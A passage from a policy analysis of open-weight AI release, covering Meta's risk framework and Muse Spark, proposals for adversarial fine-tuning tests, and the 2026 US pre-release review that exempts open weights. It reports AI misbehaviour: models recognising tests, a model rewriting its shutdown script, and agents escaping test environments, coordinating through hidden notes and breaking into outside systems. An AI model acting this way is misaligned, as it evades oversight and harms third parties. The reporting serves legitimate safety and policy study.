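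In April 2026 Meta said that its standards were the same for open models, closed models and models offered through a controlled API. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in the second version from that month, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Meta assigns a model one of three risk levels before counting its safeguards:

| Risk before safeguards | Main criterion | Condition for release |
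|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | Could not substantially contribute to a catastrophe | No specific safeguards against catastrophe required |
| High | Release could substantially contribute to a catastrophe | Safeguards must reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Release could uniquely enable a catastrophe, and safeguards cannot reduce the risk in the planned deployment | No release unless safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |

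A model can also be critical if developing it further could contribute to a catastrophe.

Because Meta judges safeguards in the context of the planned deployment, the same model could receive different risk ratings depending on how it is released. For example, if monitoring and account checks would reliably prevent a model from giving terrorists unique help with a biological weapon, its risk might be high but manageable as a hosted service. The risk would probably be critical if the model were released for download, because Meta could not monitor the people using it.

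Meta's framework is also fairly strict about marginal risk. It covers catastrophes that people could not cause with existing tools other than general-purpose AI, so Meta can't dismiss a danger merely because an earlier open-weight model also poses it. California's SB 53 has a similar rule for information. Meta tests comparable models and reports the results, but mainly as context.

Meta's framework is clearer than SB 53 or the AI Act about a model that Meta hosts in January and releases with open weights in June. Meta promises to assess the remaining risk before deployment, and to update its published report when it moves a model from closed deployment to open release. California could fine Meta, as a large developer, for breaking that promise. However, the framework only requires Meta to update the report "promptly", which could mean after it releases the weights.

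### Muse Spark, first hosted and then published

Meta had published the weights of its Llama models for years, but it launched Muse Spark in April 2026 as a closed model. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta would offer API access only to selected partners but hoped to open later versions. According to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*, the company withheld the weights because of safety concerns.

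#### What Meta found in the hosted model

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rates the model high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. Meta could not rule out that the model would materially help with an attack. To reduce the risk to moderate or lower, Meta trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added systems to detect and deter persistent abuse, and monitored users' behaviour over time. It considered the risks from cyberattacks and loss of control moderate or lower.

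The report also compares Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on bottlenecks, the difficult steps that an attacker would have to get past:

| Bottleneck test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

On these numbers, publishing Muse Spark's weights would have added little to what people could already do with model A, except in chemistry. A developer that considered only marginal risk might have published them. Meta instead kept them private and relied on safeguards that work only in a hosted service.

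Other results gave reasons for caution about the refusals. When Meta used another AI model to attack Muse Spark over several turns of conversation, 44.6% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 37.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had examined before. Meta found that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results may understate the risk after release.

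#### The promise and the release

On 10 August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favour of American open models. The same day, Meta said it planned to release the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2 (Fortune, 2026). In September, Meta still planned to do so but had not decided whether to release the weights of version 1.3, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

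On 15 October, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark, as it had promised. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), from PyTorch, an open-source project whose software many developers use to train models, confirms that this is version 1.2 and announces tools for fine-tuning it.

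Meta gave the model extra safety training because of the particular risks of open weights. It reported strong safeguards in every risk category it measured and said the model met the release thresholds in its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, apparently the successor to the April framework. Meta does not mention an adversarial fine-tuning test in the announcement, but it refers readers to the model card for detailed results.

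The April safeguards included systems that monitored for abuse, which Meta cannot use on other people's computers, so the crucial question is how the risk fell far enough without them. Without safeguards, version 1.2 may have been less dangerous than the original, although newer versions are usually more capable. Meta may also have changed its threshold or decided that the extra safety training was enough. The extra training would be a convincing reason only if the model still refused after testers tried to train the refusals away.

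Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open before its full evaluation report, which it said would be available "soon". Its report on the original Muse Spark is dated 28 April, 20 days after that model's launch. If outside experts had found a serious mistake in that earlier report, Meta could have restricted the hosted service, but it cannot recall the weights of Muse Spark Open.

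## Advisory bodies in 2025 and 2026: proposals for extra evidence

Advisory bodies and researchers proposed common rules for open release while companies were writing their own. Under most of these proposals, a developer would need stronger evidence, usually including an adversarial fine-tuning test, before publishing a model's weights than before hosting the model. The proposals are not binding, they differ on which models need the extra tests, and they rarely specify what result would be good enough.

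### RAND's review of 37 model families

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the US research institute RAND in May 2026, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that most existing tests were designed for closed models and fail to account for the risks that open release adds. They propose "proportional evaluation", which takes those risks into account, and compare it with how developers actually test open-weight models.

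The paper reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one fulfilled all four elements that the paper labels PE1 to PE4, and most fulfilled none.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites the paper to support its claims that developers rarely analyse what harm an open-weight model could do after malicious fine-tuning, and that it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

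RAND's low count fits the finding by Casper and colleagues that gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model with a published adversarial fine-tuning test done before release. But Stephen Casper of MIT is an author of both papers, so the two findings are not independent.

A review of published documents can credit developers only for the tests they report. A developer may have tested whether its model helps with biological weapons but kept the results private to avoid telling attackers what the model does well. It may also publish the results months after the weights. Documents can also make a developer look more careful than it was. For example, "We trained the model to comply with harmful requests" could describe weeks of work by specialists or an afternoon with a few hundred examples.

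Counting families also gives a small model for phones the same weight as one near the frontier. If most of the 37 families were far too weak to help with a serious attack, the missing tests matter less than the total suggests. Still, regulators and the public cannot check unpublished tests, so the review is a fair measure of how much evidence outsiders have.

### Worst-case tests and their open problems

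In August 2025, after several developers had released powerful open-weight models, UK AISI researchers described testing a model's worst-case capabilities under adversarial fine-tuning as "a crucial step" for open-weight releases. They also recommended giving auditors full access, because auditors who see only a model's answers cannot assess what a modified version could do.

UK AISI listed keeping the weights private as a strong defence for models that remain too dangerous. If a developer discovers a danger after publication, it can release a safer model so that people have less reason to use the old one. UK AISI also published an example checklist for developers to summarise how they managed the risks of an open release. All of this is technical advice, and the institute describes its ratings of the methods as its researchers' best guesses.

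Casper and colleagues explain why the evidence is hard to produce. They describe 16 unsolved technical problems, which fall into five groups:

- choosing training data so that a model does not learn dangerous skills;
- training a model to resist later tampering;
- testing what people could do with a modified model;
- releasing a model in stages;
- tracing modified copies and monitoring how people use them.

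Filtering the training data is among the most promising defences, but much is still unknown. In the research that UK AISI joined, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, so computing power is not the main obstacle. The filter also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work best when developers remove material on a whole scientific field, and less well for narrow topics or for behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. It may not work at all for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

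A model might also piece together dangerous knowledge from documents that are harmless on their own, so a developer that reports filtering its data still needs a test to show that the model lacks the dangerous skill.

Platforms such as Hugging Face host so many models, including modified copies, that they struggle to find and remove the ones that break their rules. A tampering test takes more computing power than an ordinary test because evaluators have to train the model, so Casper and colleagues call for infrastructure that can test large numbers of models efficiently. They leave governance outside the scope of their paper and do not propose a rule on which results should stop a release.

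### NIST's draft and the International AI Safety Report

NIST issued the second draft of AI 800-1, its voluntary guidance on misuse risk, in January 2025. The draft advises developers to estimate before release how much a model would add to what people can already do with existing tools, and to match their safeguards to that risk. It covers both hosted and open-weight models, but a developer planning to publish the weights would have fewer safeguards to choose from. The draft was still open for public comment when President Trump revoked the order that had led to it.

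More than 100 experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. It describes open-weight models as useful for research and business, but notes that their safeguards are easy to remove and their release cannot be reversed. It presents marginal risk as one way to assess a model, and leaves open whether some open-weight models should face special requirements.

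The report's estimate of the gap between open and closed models is already out of date. In February 2026 it put leading closed models less than a year ahead of leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier as of 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. These figures measure how long open models took to match earlier frontier scores, so they may not hold for a particular dangerous skill. If they do, officials who discover a danger in a new closed model may have only about three months before people can download a similar model.

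### Tiers of openness

*Beyond the Binary*, by three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes that the more dangerous a model could be, the more evidence its developer should need before opening it. The paper reached a wider audience in February 2026, but its text dates from July 2025, before OpenAI released gpt-oss.

Most models could still be available to everyone. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank restrict access to approved users. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. If no form of release was safe, the developer would not release the model.

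The researchers want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and tests with experts in fields such as chemical weapons. They suggest that developers present a safety case, a structured argument that links precise claims about a model's safety to the evidence for them. Because some of the relevant knowledge is classified, the institutes could work with intelligence and biosecurity agencies to turn it into guidance. Models already in circulation might not have to be withdrawn, since many might pass a credible standard.

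Their main argument for a common standard is that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to publish. They compare Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had flagged as possibly posing a high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction, with an update of DeepSeek R1 that was available for download and scored higher on general benchmarks. The comparison is weak because, as they acknowledge, those benchmarks do not match Anthropic's risk measures. A model can be better at mathematics and coding without being better at biology.

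In a later opinion piece, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel give a better example: DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests. Those models may have been safe, but outsiders had to rely on the developers' word.

Verified downloads have a weakness that sandboxes avoid. In an invented example, suppose each approved researcher has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking the weights, independently of the others. With 20 researchers, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

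1 − 0.999^20 ≈ 2%

With 500 researchers, the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. One leak can have the same effect as open release, so a scheme that screens each applicant carefully can still fail if it approves too many. A developer should therefore use verified downloads only for work that requires the weights.

### A lower threshold for open weights

Tse and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal. They argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability than a hosted one, because open weights lack a host's safeguards and reach everyone at once, from ordinary users to well-funded teams that can retrain the model. The proposal carries some weight because Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind it, publishes powerful open-weight models.

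The threshold also depends on how well society can cope with the harm. If hospitals have patched their software and DNA synthesis companies screen their orders, a country can tolerate a more capable model.

The framework sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from maliciously modified versions | Publish the weights |
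| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further precautions | Release in stages or to selected users |
| Red | The model crosses a line for unacceptable harm | Suspend or postpone the release |

Z.AI followed a similar sequence when it released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first. Z.AI then widened access and offered an API, and it published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

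The framework also covers a developer that first hosts a model and later publishes the weights. It counts a change in the mode of release as a material change, after which the developer should repeat the affected tests.

Tse and colleagues use marginal risk mainly to decide how much testing a model needs. They propose the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit for a model more capable than any closed one, and only a simplified evaluation for a model well below the frontier. This saves money, but a model two years behind the frontier might still be able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and a simplified evaluation might not detect that.

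The framework does not give a number for how much lower the threshold should be. It also leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that no substantial evidence shows open release makes it worse. In a test by Concordia AI, the other organisation behind the framework, the DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script more often without filters, which is one reason to reconsider this omission.

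### What each proposal asks for

| Source | Who should show what, and to whom | Before which release |
|---|---|---|
| Paskov and colleagues | Developers should run tests that account for the added risks of open weights | Open-weight |
| UK AISI | Developers should test the worst case under fine-tuning and give auditors full access | Open-weight |
| NIST's draft AI 800-1 | Developers should assess misuse risk and match their safeguards to it | Hosted or open-weight |
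| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No recommendation | None |
| *Beyond the Binary* | Developers should show that they meet standards developed by safety institutes and other experts | Open-weight, with stricter conditions for more advanced models |
| Casper and colleagues | No rule; researchers should develop better safeguards and tests | Mainly open-weight |
| Tse and colleagues | Developers should show that even modified versions pose an acceptable risk, with outside audits for the most capable models | Open-weight, for models near the frontier |

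The sources that agree on fine-tuning tests are less independent than they appear in the table. Casper gave feedback on the framework by Tse and colleagues, and he wrote his paper on open problems with Bengio and several UK AISI researchers. But his other co-authors include a Hugging Face employee and Rishi Bommasani, who helped develop the marginal-risk framework, so some people who have been sceptical of restrictions also support better testing.

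### The cost to small developers

A serious fine-tuning test requires specialists, computing power and sometimes dangerous data. OpenAI's gpt-oss tests assumed an attacker with at least $1 million worth of computing power. Spending that much on a test would add less than 1% to the cost of a model that took $150 million to train, but 50% to the cost of one that took $2 million.

Critics of restrictions also worry about who would replace the developers that gave up. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open weights and proposes a safe harbour for open-weight release, usually meaning protection from legal liability for those who meet certain conditions. If an expensive test only led users to switch from an untested American model to an untested Chinese one, it would do little to improve safety.

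NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that relying solely on closed models is not inherently safe, because they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. It says open weights let many researchers find and fix problems, and it calls for protections tied to demonstrated risks. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in open models, since people who run them often need its chips, but its point about outside testing is sound. Like NTIA's similar argument, though, that point supports giving the weights to researchers more than it supports releasing them to everyone.

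The cost objection is strongest against a rule that applies to every model. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Lahav and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to decide when a particular test is worth requiring. Its three-step method counts computing power, developers' time and disruption to deployment as costs, according to *Science Policy Forum Paper*, a summary by Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the paper. The method also requires, among other things, that the test be suitable for its purpose. An expensive fine-tuning test would probably fail that condition for a small model that cannot answer basic biology questions.

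Both *Beyond the Binary* and the framework by Tse and colleagues would spare most small developers by concentrating on advanced models. Size alone is a poor basis for an exemption, though, because small specialised models can have dangerous capabilities. A cheap initial test for these capabilities could identify which models need more expensive testing. Public institutes could pay for some tests, or test a base model once for the many small companies that make minor changes to it.

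Not all Chinese laboratories oppose providing extra evidence. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework with a Chinese developer, and DeepSeek has adopted a stricter standard for open release than for hosting. These commitments are voluntary, however, and laboratories could abandon them if competitors gained from ignoring them.

### Weak test methods

Another objection is that the tests are not good enough to base decisions on. In February 2026, the machine-learning professor David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe (cited in Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). The same month, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

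Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, argues that tests of dangerous capabilities are not on track to fill the role people expect of them. Outside evaluators already struggle to get access to models, and tighter security will make this harder.

The tests can also give false reassurance. Tse and colleagues report that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. They also cite research in which the best methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. A developer that asked the model only about the dangerous topic would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

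Some simple statistics show how far the methods are from proving safety. In the invented example from the irreversibility argument, a test had to miss no more than 2.5% of dangerous models before open release. To show this with 95% confidence, evaluators would have to try the test on n models known to be dangerous and catch them all, where

0.975^n ≤ 0.05

The smallest such n is 119, but RAND's review found only 37 families to examine, dangerous or not. Even if evaluators had 37 dangerous models and the test detected every one, they could conclude only that the test's miss rate was probably below about 8%.

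This is a good reason to distrust a clean result, but the test is still worth running. A bad result can stop a dangerous release, and fine-tuning can reveal abilities that the released model's refusals hide, as it did with gpt-oss. Research cited by Tse and colleagues found that the gap between a model's dangerous abilities with and without its safeguards widens as models get larger. Testing only the released version would therefore be most misleading for the largest models, which matter most.

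Developers can also make a clean result more informative by stating in advance which kind of attacker they are testing for. Zhang proposes describing the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time before the test begins, much as medical researchers fix their analysis before a trial. Others can then check and dispute a claim such as "We found no serious help for a lone biology student with $5,000 and six months", though that claim does not cover a well-funded state programme.

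For open weights, that description must also account for help from other people. The biology student may not know how to remove a model's refusals, but a more skilled team can do it once and post the modified copy online. Evaluators should therefore assume that even the least skilled attacker has the best modified copy that someone else is likely to share.

Better tests would not establish which results should stop a release. Zhang notes that government bodies recognise withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but that no clear mechanism exists for using it.

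## The White House review of 2026 and its exemption for open weights

None of these proposals binds a government. In the summer of 2026, the United States set up a pre-release review of advanced models, based on how good they are at hacking. The executive order behind the review treats hosted and open-weight models alike, but officials then reportedly exempted open weights.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

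President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". A model above a certain threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials.

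The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, and the partners use their early access to strengthen critical infrastructure. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get help accessing such models.

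Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models.

The order does not mention open weights. Because the threshold depends on what a model can do, the NSA director could designate a model whose weights the developer plans to publish. Giving access first to the government, then to trusted partners and then to everyone else would also work for an open release, since the weights stay secret until the developer posts them.

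The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground, no matter how its developer released it. The Congressional Research Service also sees possible gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or if the review is too short to reveal the risks.

### The framework shown to companies in August

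On 4 August officials went through the finished framework with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The White House did not publish it, so outsiders know it only from what people at the meetings told reporters. Axios reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. If that is accurate, officials added a closed-source requirement to a definition that had depended only on capability.

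| | Executive order, June | Framework, as sources described it in August |
|---|---|---|
| Which models it covers | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capabilities | Closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Who is in charge | The NSA director designates models | Officials from several agencies review them |
| When the government gets access | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release |
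| Open-weight models | Not mentioned | Excluded |

During the review, the model has to stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and even the company's employees have limited access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. According to Axios, the framework also says that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting open models after release. Officials could still ask to see an open model before release under that provision, but the definition gives them no reason to.

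In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) cites a source who said that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". A company could therefore disagree with the White House about whether its model qualifies.

Suppose two companies have equally capable models, both good enough to qualify, and one plans to host its model while the other plans to publish the weights. Under the framework, the government asks the first company to let it test the model and asks nothing of the second, even though only the first could withdraw its model later. The irreversibility argument supports the opposite policy. If the first company published its weights six months later, the framework would apparently not require a second review.

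### Whose models are exempt

The press accounts agree that American open models are exempt, but they differ on whether the exemption is limited to them. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reports that the exemption applies to open models made by US companies. Three people familiar with the policy described it to Politico without that limit (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). A SmarterX summary cites a Reuters report that Meta's Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron will not be tested, and a Bloomberg report that Chinese open-weight models also appear to be exempt.

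The accounts may not conflict in practice. Ramkumar also reports that only the makers of closed US models are asked to submit anything under the framework, so a Chinese model is outside it whether or not the exemption mentions China. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen.

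The wording could matter if the US government later decided to restrict Chinese models, because an exemption limited to American models would not protect them. Axios lists several tools that officials have considered. The Commerce Department could add a laboratory to its Entity List, which would effectively cut off Americans' access unless they had a licence, or security agencies could advise against using Chinese models. In 2025 the administration considered an order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Like China's rules, that order would have placed the obligations on whoever ran the service.

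Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) reported in mid-July that an unnamed senior official also had not ruled out further action over China. At the same briefing, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that the June order "also includes open-source scanning". He probably meant open-source software rather than open-weight models, because the only scanning in the order is for software vulnerabilities.

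#### Whether better open models would lose the exemption

The exemption may not last. The Daily Signal reported that officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models to the review. Xinhua, relaying American press reports, wrote that open models might face review after a breakthrough in capability. According to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back*, WIRED reported later in August that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier level.

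The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers as an unanswered question. Outsiders therefore could not check whether officials had made the change WIRED described.

Even if they had, which open models qualified for review would depend on how "frontier level" was defined. Under a fixed threshold, an open model qualifies once it matches the closed models that first worried officials at hacking. If the threshold rises with the best closed models, an open model that trails them by a few months never qualifies. UK AISI estimated in July that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, which means they would match the closed models of June 2026 between October 2026 and January 2027. The best closed models would have improved by then, so a rising threshold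 would allow those open models to be released without review.

### The industry letter

On 24 July, eleven days before the meeting, 25 companies and organisations signed the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which NVIDIA published. They included Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. The signatories conceded that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and not to confuse ordinary distillation with misappropriation.

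The letter opposes prohibiting open weights but does not object to testing them before release. It praises rigorous evaluation and red teaming, and it does not mention the federal review. A signatory could have accepted a 30-day review without contradicting the letter.

Companies also made their case in person. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in the week before the August meeting. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), Nvidia staff then took part in the meetings, where open-source models came up.

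In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association. MacCarthy says the campaign responded to talk of restricting Chinese open models and "overshot its mark". MacCarthy agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but does not think this is a reason to exempt them from safety review.

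### The reasons for the exemption

With the framework secret, the reasons for the exemption have to come from press reports and from the wider debate.

#### Removable safeguards

MacCarthy rejects the common argument that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them in minutes. He replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, by distillation or fine-tuning, and that the possibility of removal is no reason not to build safeguards. He accepts that removal is dangerous, and describes a test by Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI. Yoon asked a Chinese open-weight model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered.

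The comparison with closed models is weak. Distilling a closed model produces a second model and leaves the host's filters on the original in place, and a host that sells fine-tuning still controls the fine-tuned model. MacCarthy could have based a better answer on the order itself, which is about measuring what a model can do. If users can remove the safeguards, evaluators should test the model without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

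The 30 days are also useful even if every safeguard fails. Officials can learn what kinds of attack to expect, and trusted partners with early access can find and patch flaws in their own systems. This head start matters more before an open release, because nobody can withdraw the model once attackers have downloaded it.

#### The lead of closed models

The separate exemption for open weights matters only for models good enough at hacking to meet the capability threshold, since the threshold already leaves out weaker ones. Ramkumar reports that Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to submit their closed models because they fall short of it. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models do not yet offer the capabilities of the top American ones. This marginal-risk argument is reasonable while that remains true, but it does not apply to an open model that meets the threshold.

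The invented example from the irreversibility argument shows how much depends on this lead. The benefit of publishing is 1, spread over 36 months. The chance of an undetected dangerous capability is 0.2%, and misuse would cause harm of 10 per month. Suppose a one-month review would reveal a dangerous capability half the time, and the developer would then keep the weights private. The delay reduces the benefit by about 1/36, or 0.028.

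| Share of the harm that the release adds | Expected loss without review | Expected loss that the review prevents | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.028 |
| 10% | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0.028 |
| 5% | 0.036 | 0.018 | 0.028 |

The review is clearly worthwhile for an open model that adds a lot to what people can already do, but not for one that adds little. The break-even point is about 8%. It would be higher if most of a model's benefit came in its first few weeks, as it might when competitors release new models every month.

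#### Competition with China

Politico's reporters describe an administration that wants to reduce security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States loses the race with China. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the exemption may be a sign that the administration wants more American open models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seems more afraid of "a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

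Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thinks the exemption could instead give Chinese open-source companies a boost. That is plausible when they compete with American closed models, which face the review. But among open models, the exemption helps American developers. Without it, the review could put them up to 30 days behind their Chinese rivals, who would not have submitted their models.

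MacCarthy would require every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic, to meet American safety rules as a condition of access to the US market, and would ban those that fail. The reporter Tony Peng objects that people share published weights worldwide within minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate users. MacCarthy likens this objection to the claim that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. People usually download weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all these companies.

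This is a good answer about ordinary businesses and casual misusers, but a less convincing one about determined attackers. Somebody has to make each gun, whereas one surviving copy of a file, as with Stable Diffusion 1.5, can supply every attacker.

Enforcement is also much easier before release. Officials can ask to test an American company's unreleased weights as easily as they can ask to test a hosted model. For foreign developers, MacCarthy relied on cooperation with China and hoped that safety talks due to begin in September would be a start. Access to the American market gives Washington some leverage in those talks, but less over a laboratory that gives its weights away than over one that sells a service.

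### The Hugging Face intrusion

In late July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July in its own analysis, which the Daily Signal cites. Nolan reports that OpenAI researchers later traced the incident to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model struggled with their security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. Over time the agents came to use the notes to share partial exploits and divide up the work.

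The intrusion fits the industry letter's warning about relying only on closed models. Hugging Face had signed the letter, which does not mention the break-in. PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models* argues instead that break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models weaken the case for exempting open models from the same scrutiny.

MacCarthy concedes that closed models caused some of the most disturbing incidents, but adds that Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's site. MacCarthy also cites Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model that reached the internet during a security test and altered an outside company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, when it was already planning to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in a rule that would exempt version 1.2 from the tests version 1.1 should face because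 Meta planned to publish its weights.

The Muse Spark example is persuasive because a model that attacks other companies during testing is equally dangerous whether its developer later hosts or publishes it. But the federal review could have done little about any of these incidents. Officials asked for nearly finished models, at most 30 days before release, while the trouble at OpenAI began in May with agents testing an unreleased model. The intrusion is better evidence for stricter controls inside laboratories than for or against exempting open weights.

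### Whether review has become approval

Adam Conner, who also wrote the October article on the framework's open questions, argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the review is voluntary in name only. He relies mainly on events in the weeks after the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

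Ramkumar reports that industry executives consider it risky to bypass the review, particularly if someone later raises safety concerns about the model. Critics of the review include both Trump's opponents on the left and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute, who speaks of a "de facto licensing regime".

The legal reply, according to Just Security, is that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute, and courts would have stopped any attempt. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* reads Section 3(c) as a rejection of "an FDA for AI", meaning an agency that approves models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. But it adds that a benchmark that could show when a model has become dangerous would provide a foundation for compulsory review.

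Section 3(c) of the order states only that Section 3 creates no licensing power, and the Commerce Department relied on export law in its action against Anthropic. Conner therefore overstates the conflict in calling the action a stark contradiction of the order. But companies still have little protection, because export law lets the government punish a developer that ignores a "voluntary" request.

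For the few companies with the most capable hosted models, "approval in practice" fairly describes June and early July. OpenAI held back a finished product at the government's request and released it widely after officials agreed. But both cases came before the August framework, so they are weak evidence of how officials have used it since. A Semafor columnist thought the process was still too new for there to be much to hide. An informal system can be harder on companies than licensing, because a licensing law would normally set out criteria and let an applicant challenge a refusal in court.

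The claim fits open weights much less well. The reported framework does not call for their publishers to wait for approval, and export law generally does not reach weights that are already public. But these publishers do not get the government's approval either. Nolan reports that companies working with open weights do not know whether they may submit a model, and that some fear customers will turn to closed models that seem "government-approved".

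In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework. They argued that sharing it only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source laboratories. The framework was still secret the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Letting publishers of open weights volunteer for the review would partly address this complaint and give officials some evidence before an irreversible release.

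### The Accord on Super Intelligence

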